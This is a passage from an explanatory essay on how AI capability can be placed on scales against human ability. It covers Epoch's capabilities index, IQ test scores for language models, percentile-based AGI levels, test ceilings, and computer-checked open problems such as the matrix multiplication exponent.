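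The most thorough test of the question uses individual answers instead of total scores. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, gave 109,564 questions to 65 models. They wanted to predict how a model would do on 112 kinds of task it had not yet attempted. A formula with one general ability and three narrower ones did this better than one with a single ability. Given a model's answers to 16 well-chosen questions, the four-ability formula was off by less than 7 percentage points on average.

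The fact that so few answers are enough suggests that models differ mainly along one dimension, with some smaller differences besides. However, Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models, which now matter most, out of their main analysis.

### Whether equal steps on the index mean anything

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities need not change linearly with the index.

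Lewis (2026), in the essay *General capability* cited earlier, disputes even the limited claim that a ten-point step has a single meaning in terms of test results. If every benchmark had the same slope, ten points would multiply the odds of success by the same factor on all of them, as a fixed Elo gain does against every opponent. But the slopes differ, and ten extra points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Leaving out the benchmarks with unusual slopes would give the step a single meaning, but it would only describe how well a system answers the remaining questions, and answering maths questions well is not quite the same as being good at maths.

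Epoch's index and METR's time horizon can make the same progress look very different. At the index's launch, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. Measured in minutes, that gain of 426 is larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. At five points per doubling, it is between six and seven index points, about a third of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Both scales put the models in nearly the same order, so we can't tell from the measurements which picture is right.

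The choice affects claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, with the change coming at about the time reasoning models appeared. Lewis offers another explanation. New benchmarks from 2024 onwards concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new models were built for, and their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. A scale that favours what the newest models do best will show them pulling ahead faster. WeirdML, a single benchmark whose slope does not change over time, shows no acceleration.

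Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up in 2024, by 40% by Epoch's estimate, though Lewis suspects a similar join in METR's suite between very short tasks and longer ones. When Ho and colleagues tested their method of detecting accelerations on simulated data with a steady trend, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time. An acceleration in 2024 is still quite likely, given how much better reasoning models are at the work people use them for, but its size is uncertain.

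School testing has had the same difficulty for decades. Examiners link tests for successive school years to track children's progress, but some linking methods show the gaps between pupils widening with age and others show them shrinking. The index has only about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, compared with the hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils available to examiners.

The same doubt applies to the distances between people. In the Policy Lab's first study, the domain expert is 1.99 units above the average human and 1.99 units below the top performer. There is little doubt about the order of the three, but the gaps are equal only on this curve, with these benchmarks, and with the gold medallist counted as a top performer.

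## Why IQ does not work as a scale for AI

IQ seems to avoid the shortage of human scores that weakened the scales in the previous section, because test publishers have already tested thousands of people and anyone can look up how common a score is. A model's score on the same test should show directly how it compares with average and exceptional people.

### From a rank to a number

An IQ score restates a rank. The publisher gives the test to a norm sample, a group chosen to represent the population, and records what share of that group each raw score beats. It then finds the point on a bell curve with the same share of the area below it, and counts how many standard deviations, z, that point lies above or below the middle:

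IQ = 100 + 15 × z

Someone who does better than 84% of the sample is one standard deviation above the middle and gets 115. Beating 97.7% gives 130, the usual entry score for Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. About one person in 740 reaches 145. The best of eight billion people would be 6.33 standard deviations above the middle, with an IQ of 195. A score of 200 should occur once in 76 billion people, so nobody could check it against a real person, even by testing everyone alive.

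In practice, the data stop at much lower scores. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV) has a norm sample of 2,200 people, 200 of them aged 25 to 29. Ranking first among 200 people corresponds to an IQ of 139, and ranking first among 2,200 corresponds to 150. Publishers can assign higher scores only by extrapolating beyond the people they tested.

A rank also doesn't show the size of a lead. If a publisher scored 2,200 runners this way, the winner would get 150 whether she finished a second or an hour ahead of the field. A motorcycle that came first would also get 150.

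### The scores that models get

The best-known IQ scores for AI come from TrackingAI, a website run by the American journalist Maxim Lott. Every week it gives more than 30 models Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, a free online test of 35 visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the test-taker chooses one of six shapes to complete a pattern. People get 25 minutes, and scores are reported only between 85 and 145. Mensa Norway warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one. TrackingAI also has a second set of puzzles that it has never published.

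| Model | Public puzzles | Unpublished puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| o3, at its release in 2025 | 136 | 116 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | – | 130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July to September 2026 | 145 | 136 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 151 | – |

The o3 scores come from CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. The unpublished scores for 2026 come from ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). The scores of 145 and 151 come from 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), which also reports that the top two models answered all 35 puzzles correctly seven times in a row.

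The score of 151 is higher than any Mensa Norway gives. *AIs ranked by IQ*, Lott's essay of March 2024, explains how he extended the scale below the test's lowest score. A model with 13 right answers got 85, and each puzzle was worth about 3 points there, so he subtracted 3 for each further mistake. He now extends the scale the same way at the top, where 34 right answers give 148 and 35 give 151. All these scores fit the formula IQ = 46 + 3 × right answers. A model that guesses at random gets about 6 puzzles right, which gives it an IQ of 64, the same as the worst chatbot's score in 2024.

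On the bell curve, one person in 3,000 scores 151 or higher, and one in 740 scores 145 or higher. On this test, those two scores are only two puzzles apart. Only two models have ever solved puzzle 33, so the lead of the top two over the rest depends largely on that one question.

### Why a few puzzles can stand for general ability in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A psychologist can therefore use 35 visual puzzles to get some idea of how well a person would follow an argument or learn a new job. The norm sample contains no machines, so it provides no evidence that AI systems follow the same pattern.

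Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe's 2003 paper *A Computer Program Capable of Passing I.Q. Tests* describes a program of under a thousand lines that used simple rules for common question types, such as continuing a series of numbers. It scored close to the human average on many published tests. The program could only answer the types of question it had rules for, whereas a person with the same score can also hold a conversation and cook a meal.

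Language models are far more capable than earlier AI systems, but they can still score high on an IQ test and fail an easy question. In March 2023 a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a Wechsler test, and it scored 155. It could not answer a riddle asking for the name of the father of Sebastian's children, according to NetEase (网易).

Measurement invariance, the property that the scales in the previous section lacked, is the condition that would rule out such cases. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) states it as

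F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the test score, w is the ability the test is meant to measure, and v is the group the test-taker belongs to. F gives the chance of each possible score. The equation means that a person and a machine with the same ability should have the same chance of getting each score. ChatGPT violates this condition if a person with the same general verbal ability would score well below 155.

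Researchers can check this by fitting a line to each group:

expected score = intercept + loading × ability

The loading is how much the score rises with ability, and the intercept is the expected score at the zero point of the ability scale. If only the loadings match, we can compare differences between people with differences between models. To compare a person with a model, the intercepts must match too. *Position* (2025), a paper against testing AI with human tests, shows that invariance between people and language models fails on a personality questionnaire. This is only indirect evidence about IQ, because the questionnaire doesn't measure ability.

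### The Wechsler results

More direct evidence comes from Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*. They turned most of the WAIS-IV into prompts, gave it to ten models, and had clinical psychologists score the answers against norms for people aged 25 to 29. They could not calculate an overall IQ for any model, because that requires tests of processing speed, and they saw no way to give those to a model faithfully. Six of the models could see images and took all three of the remaining parts. These are the results for three of them:

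| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4 Turbo's verbal score puts it in the top 1% of people, and its perceptual score puts it in the bottom 0.1%. At most about 0.2% of the norm sample have a gap that large between the two scores. Its three scores average 112, which would be fairly bright for a person, but that average doesn't describe any of the three results.

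The smallest model, Gemini Nano, scored unevenly even within a single part of the test. It repeated nine digits in order but only three in reverse, and only about 1% of people have a gap that large. It also failed every question that required sorting a mixed string of letters and numbers.

These are old models, and newer ones handle images much better. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, wrote harder tests of the same kinds and gave them to six versions of Google's Gemini. Accuracy on visual patterns rose from 29% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the same kind of algebra problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% when the problems were in words and 69% when they were in pictures, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% on both. The study's conclusion that a deep divide between language and vision remains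 fits its older models better than its newest one, although Gemini 3.1 Pro still wrongly answered a fifth of the questions that asked what was missing from a picture.

### Repeating nine digits

The models' high working memory scores have little to do with intelligence. In the digit span test, the psychologist reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it. The longest string has nine digits, and 17.5% of people in their late twenties can repeat it. All ten models could, including Google's Gemini Nano, which is small enough to run on a device's own chip.

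A person hears the digits once and must remember them, while the model still has them in its prompt and only has to copy them, an advantage that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge. In the 2026 study, they extended the strings to as many as 1,600 characters and had the models choose the correct copy, reversal or sorted version from four options. Gemini 3.0 Flash made no mistakes on any of the four memory tests. Its human-normed score would still be about 150, because the WAIS-IV cannot record a higher one.

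*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) leaves working memory and processing speed out of its list of AI abilities, on the grounds that neither is very informative about a machine. Removing them from an IQ test would improve it for AI, but the published norms for the overall score include both. The publisher would have to calculate new norms, and someone would have to decide which other human subtests to keep.

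### Puzzles and answers on the web

Models learn from text and images on the web, and the Mensa Norway puzzles are freely available there. NetEase published the hardest one, puzzle 33, with its answer. A later model could get it right by reproducing the answer from that page.

In the table of scores, o3 did 20 points better on the public puzzles than on the unpublished ones, a difference of nearly seven puzzles at Lott's rate. The model may have remembered some of the public puzzles, and the unpublished set may also be harder. Giving both sets to the same group of people would show how much the sets differ in difficulty. For GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was only 9 points, but its public score was close to the maximum, which left less room for a gap.

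GPT-5.6 Sol scored 136 on unpublished puzzles, which would still put it ahead of about 99% of people, so leakage does not fully explain its high scores. But these visual puzzles follow a limited number of rules, and a model can practise on thousands of similar ones without seeing those in the test, while most people in a norm sample take the test unprepared.

### Fifteen points do not always mean the same thing

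As the first section explained, Stevens classed IQ tests as ordinal scales. The steps between scores are equal because publishers fit the ranks to a bell curve. Going from 100 to 115 means overtaking 34% of the population, while going from 145 to 160 means overtaking about 0.13%. Neither percentage measures how much more the higher scorer can do.

The same difference in IQ can represent different numbers of right answers on different tests. *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests* reproduces the original norms of a 48-question test by Ron Hoeflin, who wrote puzzles for people with very high IQs. Eight right answers gave an IQ of 134 and 22 gave 150, so 14 more right answers raised the score by 16 points. On Lott's scale, about five more right answers raise it by the same amount. Hoeflin also revised his norms repeatedly, and a later table in the same collection uses his sixth version.

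Trends in IQ are therefore hard to interpret. The best model's score on the public puzzles rose from just over 100 in March 2024 to 151 in September 2026, or about 20 points a year. At that rate, a model would reach 195, the level of the best of eight billion people, in late 2028. But the test can't give a score above 151, and nobody knows what performance would correspond to 195.

### The general factor in AI models

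There is a good argument for using IQ for AI, because models' scores on different tests are correlated, as people's are. Factor analysis measures how strongly by estimating the single hidden quantity that accounts for the most variation in the scores.

Ilić and Gignac applied the method to 591 language models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation between models, compared with 40 to 50% in typical human samples. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the average correlation between Ilić and Gignac's tests as 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tested 156 models on ten benchmarks and similarly found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation.

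Smaller samples show a less consistent pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), all the correlations among six well-known benchmarks are positive, but the one between writing code and hard general knowledge is only 0.04. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

This evidence supports ranking models by a single number, as Epoch's index does, and using a few results to predict others. It also suggests that rising scores on visual puzzles reflect real progress, since the models that lead on them tend to lead on other tests too. It doesn't show that the general factor in models is the same as the one in people. A sample mixing six-year-olds with adults would also have a very strong general factor, mostly because of age, and models differ at least as much in size and training. Zhou and colleagues note that the factors depend heavily on which systems and benchmarks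 the analysis includes. Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor they found general intelligence, partly because their tests included no spatial tasks.

Even if test scores correlated in the same way among models as among people, that would not be enough to put models on the human scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point on visual puzzles goes with one extra point on planning in both groups, but that people score the same on both tests while every model scores 60 points lower on planning. Each group then has a perfect general factor, with the same loadings but different intercepts. A person who scores 140 on the puzzles also scores 140 on planning, while a model with the same puzzle score gets 80.

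The Wechsler results show something like this. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the positive correlations break down once perceptual tests are included. But across their six models that could process images, verbal and perceptual scores have a correlation of about 0.5, while perceptual and working memory scores have almost none. Six models are far too few to establish these correlations. The gap between verbal and perceptual scores is much clearer, because all six models scored between 64 and 89 points higher on the verbal part.

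### A measure without a norm group

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues responded to these problems in 2026 by scoring models against other models. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a more radical solution in 2007, a definition of intelligence that needs no comparison group at all. They imagined an agent, π, placed in an environment, μ, where it acts, observes what happens and collects rewards. Its intelligence is its expected reward across every environment that a computer program could describe:

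Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment, scaled to at most 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits gets about one millionth. Simple environments therefore count most, but an agent needs to do well in many kinds to score highly. A person, a chess engine and a language model would all be scored on the same scale, and adding or removing test-takers would not change the other scores.

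Nobody can calculate that number. To prove that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program, including any still running that might yet produce the right output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop, so no general method can find K. The sum also runs over infinitely many environments.

In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness approximated the measure by generating random programs in a small programming language, using them as environments, and comparing a few simple learning agents by their average reward. But the length of a program depends on the language, so the choice of language affects how much weight each environment gets. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that this choice can give almost any agent a score close to the measure's maximum or minimum.

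## Scales anchored to the human population and where they end

IQ turns a person's rank into points on a bell curve. Some researchers instead define each level of ability by the share of people who reach it. These levels are easy to understand, but they end at or near the best human because there are no people above that point to count.

### Percentile bands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most mental tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, replaced that single finishing line with five levels:

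| Level | Minimum performance | Examples at a single task |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold |

The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill. A system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of literate people fluent in English.

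To hold a level as a general system, an AI must reach it on most mental tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues expected the required share to be very high but below 100%, since no person can do everything. In 2023 they rated the chatbots of the time Level 1 overall, although these already wrote short essays at Level 2. They proposed no test for assigning the levels.

The levels cover very unequal ranges of skill. In a profession of two million people, Level 4 runs from 20,000th place to first. The person in 20,000th place is about 2.3 standard deviations above the median and the best person is about 5 above, so Level 4 covers more than half the distance from the median to the best person.

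Level 5 has no upper limit. It includes Stockfish, which leads Magnus Carlsen by roughly 800 Elo points, and it would also include an engine that was reliably 50 points better than him. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass the median person across virtually all human activities, which excludes specialists such as AlphaGo, but it doesn't quantify "far".

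*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets a numerical threshold for its top level. It divides the average difference in quality between the AI and a panel of experts on a family of tasks by the standard error of that difference, and suggests a minimum of 2. This ratio measures how certain the lead is, not how large it is. Suppose an AI beats the experts by an average of 1 point out of 100, and the difference varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. After 100 tasks, the standard error is 1 point, so the ratio is 1 and the AI falls short. After 400 tasks, the standard error is half a point, so the same lead gives a ratio of 2 and the AI passes.

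### A score that stops at a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests, and give each a maximum of 10%:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
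| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Because each ability is capped, a system gets no credit for exceeding people. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so a system that proves theorems no mathematician could prove would get the same 10%. Speed has ten parts worth 1% each. Both models earned the full 1% each for reading, writing and arithmetic, so doing these even faster would not raise their scores. They earned nothing for the other seven parts, which include reaction time and moving a mouse.

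The cap suits the purpose, which is to find abilities that AI lacks. But adding up the ten scores can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% in total but can't store long-term memories, and so would have a form of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

A score of 100% stands for someone who has mastered all the tested areas, which is much more than a college degree requires. People grade the tasks by hand with whatever tests are best at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but two graders can give the same model different totals.

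### Levels that count how few people succeed

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose levels on which each step up means that a fixed factor fewer of the world's people succeed. If p is the share who succeed at a task and B is the factor, the task's level is

L = −log_B(p)

If each level divides the share of people who can do a task by 10, tasks that 10–100% of people can do are at level 0 to 1, those that 1–10% can do are at level 1 to 2, and those that 0.1–1% can do are at level 2 to 3. Most of this scale covers the top 1%, which Morris and colleagues put into a single band.

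Finding p is difficult because nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues started from five public sources, including PISA (an international test of 15-year-olds), that report how many people answered each question correctly. They gave a language model each question with its answer, the success rate and a description of the test-takers, and had it estimate the success rate for the whole world. The model had to allow for age, schooling, health and how much people forget after leaving school.

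One PISA question gives a formula for walking, n/P = 140, where n is the number of steps per minute and P is the length of a step in metres. Students have to work out the speed of Bernard, whose steps are 0.80 metres long. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, so he covers 89.6 metres a minute, or 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of the students got it right. If the language model estimated that 8% of the world's people would (an invented figure), the level would be −log₁₀(0.08), or 1.1. Romero and colleagues also use a second version of the level formula that adds half a level, so anyone quoting a level has to state which version they used.

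A language model also rated what each question demands, using the 18 scales of Zhou and colleagues, each of which runs from 0 to 5 and beyond. The original assumption was that one step on any of these scales makes success about ten times rarer. Romero and colleagues tested this by taking the questions in which one demand was the greatest, averaging their estimated rarity at each level, and fitting a line through the averages. The slope gives the real factor for that demand:

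| Main demand of the question | Factor per level | Level at one person in eight billion |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how much there is to read and do) | 32 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 8.0 |
| *Original assumption* | *10* | *9.9* |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 14 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 41 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 99 |

Moving up five steps makes success about 33 million times rarer in volume but only about three times rarer in spatial reasoning. If Bernard's question mainly tests quantitative reasoning, the fitted factor puts it at level 4.6 instead of 1.1.

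The choice of factor also changes how a model compares with people. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time, and they put Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from 2024, at 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. About one person in 20,000 can answer questions at that level if the factor is 10, compared with one in 1,100 if the fitted factor for knowledge is used.

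These factors are rough, since each comes from a line fitted to at most five averages. For social reasoning the line slopes the wrong way: more people could answer the questions rated as harder. Romero and colleagues think they had too few examples.

### Can a language model estimate for the whole world?

Romero and colleagues tested the extrapolation on smaller groups where they knew the answer. They gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as the men or the younger people, and had them predict the rate for everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points. Assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup gave a larger error, 6.8 points.

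They did not help on TIMSS, a school test of mathematics and science, where the subgroups were countries. The models were wrong by 12 to 16 points on average, compared with 13 for the assumption that all countries are alike. Their predictions correlated with the real rates at only 0.53 to 0.71, while the unadjusted rates correlated at 0.83. The results were worst for a group of countries that included Singapore, Finland and Egypt, where the correlation was practically zero.

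Even the good result on ICAR would not be accurate enough for measuring rare abilities. At level 2 and above, at most 1% of people succeed, so an error of 3 percentage points is larger than the success rate being measured. School tests can calibrate the levels that many people reach, but the levels near the top human come from extending the fitted line.

### One person in eight billion

With a factor of 10, eight people in the world can do a task at level 9, and one can do a task at level 9.9. If no one can do a task, the share is zero and the formula gives infinity. A task slightly too hard for the best person alive would therefore get the same level as a task a million times harder. IQ reaches the same limit at a score of about 195.

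Rarity is also different from difficulty. Speaking a language with ten living speakers would be at level 8.9, although any child who grew up with it would speak it well. Many specialist skills are rare mostly because few people have had a reason to learn them. This problem gets worse near the top of the scale, where a few more students could change a task's level. A model that has read widely will therefore reach very high levels on this scale, even if it is no better than people at anything that many of them have tried hard to do.

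### Full marks

Any test with a maximum score reaches its limit below the level of the best humans. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students, AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored the maximum of 42 points, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026).

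That puts the AI systems on a par with the top 1% of contestants. On the scale of Morris and colleagues, they would count as Level 4 among those contestants, because a system that ties with seven people has not outperformed everyone. No system could reach Level 5 on a test where someone gets full marks. The scores also can't show whether the AI systems could barely solve the six problems or could have solved sixty like them in the same time.

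A harder contest gives slightly more information. At the 2025 ICPC, the top university programming contest, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The system's one-problem lead might have been much larger if the organisers had set more problems.

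Testers usually respond by writing harder questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, introduced Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests. Its questions are at the frontier of human knowledge, but the experts who wrote them also wrote the answers, so a perfect score only means that a model agrees with them on every question.

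Mistakes in the answer key lower the ceiling further. If 4 of 100 answers in the key are wrong, a system that is always right scores 96, and one that scores 100 has repeated the experts' mistakes. Testers therefore need to check the key when AI outscores people. *FlowBench* (2026), which tests spatial questions about scenes where something has moved, reports such a check. On questions about counts and distances, GPT-6 Astra got 86% right and people got 71%, though they answered different sets of questions. The researchers re-examined every question that both human participants had missed and found that the key was right each time. People had mostly answered as though nothing had moved.

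The people who wrote that key could do better than the participants because they had more time and information. Answer keys written by humans can therefore measure AI performance above that of a typical test-taker, but not above what the best experts can establish given unlimited time. Essays and proofs graded by humans have a similar limit, because graders can't correctly mark an argument they can't follow.

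### Tests that people find easy

Some tests set human performance as the maximum score from the start. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the games isolate abstract reasoning and require the same planning and adaptation as real tasks. Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that people scored 100% and leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The human figure means that people could solve every game, which is a higher standard than a typical player's score.

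Models caught up in about eight months. In March the leading models all scored near zero, so the test could barely distinguish them. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The test will soon have trouble distinguishing leading models again, because they will all score near 100%.

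*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people but that leading models sometimes get wrong. One shows a group of coffee mugs, and the task is to count those in front with no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models got 96–98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across four versions of a question.

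Most of that drop follows from simple arithmetic. A model or person that is right 97% of the time and makes mistakes independently will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The types of mistakes are more informative than their number. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

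People still have a very large lead on some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models in July, GPT-5.5, solved nine problems, or 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved three. The people's odds of success were about 200 times those of GPT-5.5, which corresponds to an Elo gap of about 930 points. This comparison is rough because it uses three people and treats all the problems as equally hard, but it suggests that people led on this test by about as much as the top chess engine leads Carlsen.

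A model that closes such a gap has only matched ordinary people. These tests can show which human abilities a system lacks, but they cannot measure further progress once it has them.

### Playing against each other

Head-to-head contests have no maximum score, since a stronger opponent is always harder to beat. They suit games, but researchers could extend them to other fields by having each side set problems for the other, as mathematicians once did. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Fior each set the other 30 problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, while Fior made little progress on Tartaglia's.

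That result shows two weaknesses of the method. A score close to 30–0 gives only a minimum for the gap, just as it would in chess. The score also depended on one piece of knowledge, because all of Fior's problems were cubic equations of a kind Tartaglia had learned to solve shortly before the deadline. A modern contestant could exploit this second weakness by multiplying two enormous prime numbers and challenging the opponent to find them from the product. Neither side could solve that problem without knowing the answer in advance, so winning would not show greater mathematical ability.

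Fields without a winner need a judge to compare the two sides' work. If the judge is a person, the human ceiling returns.

### Open problems that a computer can check

Computer-checked proofs remove the need for a human answer key. Someone states the problem precisely, the AI writes a proof, and a program verifies every step. Checking the steps doesn't require the skill needed to find the proof.

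The best example is matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing that combines two grids of numbers. For grids with n rows and n columns, the method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications. Faster methods have a smaller exponent. In more than 50 years of searching for the smallest possible exponent, researchers had got it down to about 2.37, and many expected the answer to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 2.25 in October 2026, and in November a proof that no method can have a smaller one.

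No person had done either of these things, although many of the best people in the field had tried. This is much stronger evidence of superhuman performance than a perfect score in a contest. It still doesn't show how far the system is ahead of them. Several ways of turning the result into a distance give very different answers:

| Way of measuring the advance from 2.37 to 2.25 | Result |
|---|---|
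| Share of the whole distance from 3 to 2.25 | 16% |
| Saving in operations when n is 10,000 | 3-fold |
| Saving in operations when n is a trillion | 29-fold |
| Years needed at the human pace of 1969–1990 | About 6 |
| Years needed at the human pace of 1990–2024 | About 1,000 |

The last two rows differ so much because human progress nearly stopped. Volker Strassen found an exponent of 2.81 in 1969, and by 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had reached 2.376. Over the next 34 years, it fell by only 0.004. The savings in operations do not include constant factors, which can make a method with a low exponent useless in practice.

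Counting failed human attempts doesn't help much either, because it gives only a minimum for the gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that specialists had spent 2,000 working years on the problem without finding the answer. If their chance of success was the same in each working year, it was probably below one in 670. It could be just below that, in which case a few more decades of work by a large group might have been enough, or it could be a thousand times smaller.

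The system's own success rate is also unknown. To estimate it, outsiders would need a list of open problems fixed in advance and a record of every attempt and its cost. Companies tend to announce the problems their systems solve, and one success is little evidence of how many others the same system could solve. Outside researchers have since re-proved the faster method, so people can follow and check the work even though they did not find the method first.

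A fixed list of open problems would be a better measure. If one superhuman AI system solved 4 of 100 problems and another solved 12 of the same 100, their scores would separate them well. But people would score zero, because the list contains only problems that people have failed to solve. To put the top human on the same scale, testers would have to add some problems that people had recently solved and no AI had seen.

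### Tasks with no maximum score

The best human is easier to place on a scale built from optimisation tasks, such as making a program faster or a design lighter. People and AI systems can attempt the same tasks, as they did in RE-Bench, and a better result always earns a better score.

Scores can understate an AI's progress near the limit of what is possible. Suppose no program for a task could finish in less than 8.9 seconds. If the best people get the running time down to 10 seconds and an AI gets it down to 9, the AI has found almost all of the remaining improvement, even though it gained only one second. Converting scores into human working time, as METR did to compare two Claude models, gives a more meaningful unit, but the conversion stops working once the AI achieves a result that people never reach.

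Matrix multiplication was also an optimisation task, with the exponent as its score. The November 2026 proof established the best possible value, so every later system can at most tie it. Researchers often can't tell in advance whether a task still has room for improvement, so using many such tasks is safer than relying on one.

### Difficulty estimated from AI models alone

The remaining option is to leave people out and estimate each question's difficulty from AI models' successes and failures. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works this way, and it can keep ranking systems long after they have passed every human on every question.

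Comparing models with each other requires questions that some get right and others get wrong, so testers must keep adding harder ones whose answers an expert knows or a computer can check. Zhou and colleagues avoid relying on other models by rating the questions directly, and they say that their scales could later include questions at level 7 or 8. The ratings come from a language model, which agreed well with five people on a sample of existing questions, but the same check would not work on questions too hard for all five.

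An index without people on it gives distances between models but not the distance from any model to the top human. Researchers can estimate that distance by testing experts and an older model on the same questions, then using the index to measure how far newer models have moved past the older one. The Swedish chess list also combines comparisons in this way, but all of them come from games played under similar rules. The index compares newer models using new benchmarks, often in programming and mathematics. The gain of about 12 points from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, may therefore reflect a different mix of abilities from the one on which GPT-5 was compared with the experts.

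## From a rating gap to a chance of winning when luck and hidden information matter

In an even game of Go, KataGo would beat nearly any professional nearly every time. The poker program Pluribus also plays better than top professionals, but its advantage hardly shows in a single hand. How reliably better decisions produce wins depends on how much luck affects each result, how many results count, and the best result the game allows.

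### Luck and repetition

Suppose one side gains a small edge in an average round, where a round can be a move, a hand or a whole game. Luck also shifts each result by a typical amount, its standard deviation. After n rounds the expected lead is n times the edge. The typical effect of luck grows only with √n, because good and bad luck partly cancel. This gives

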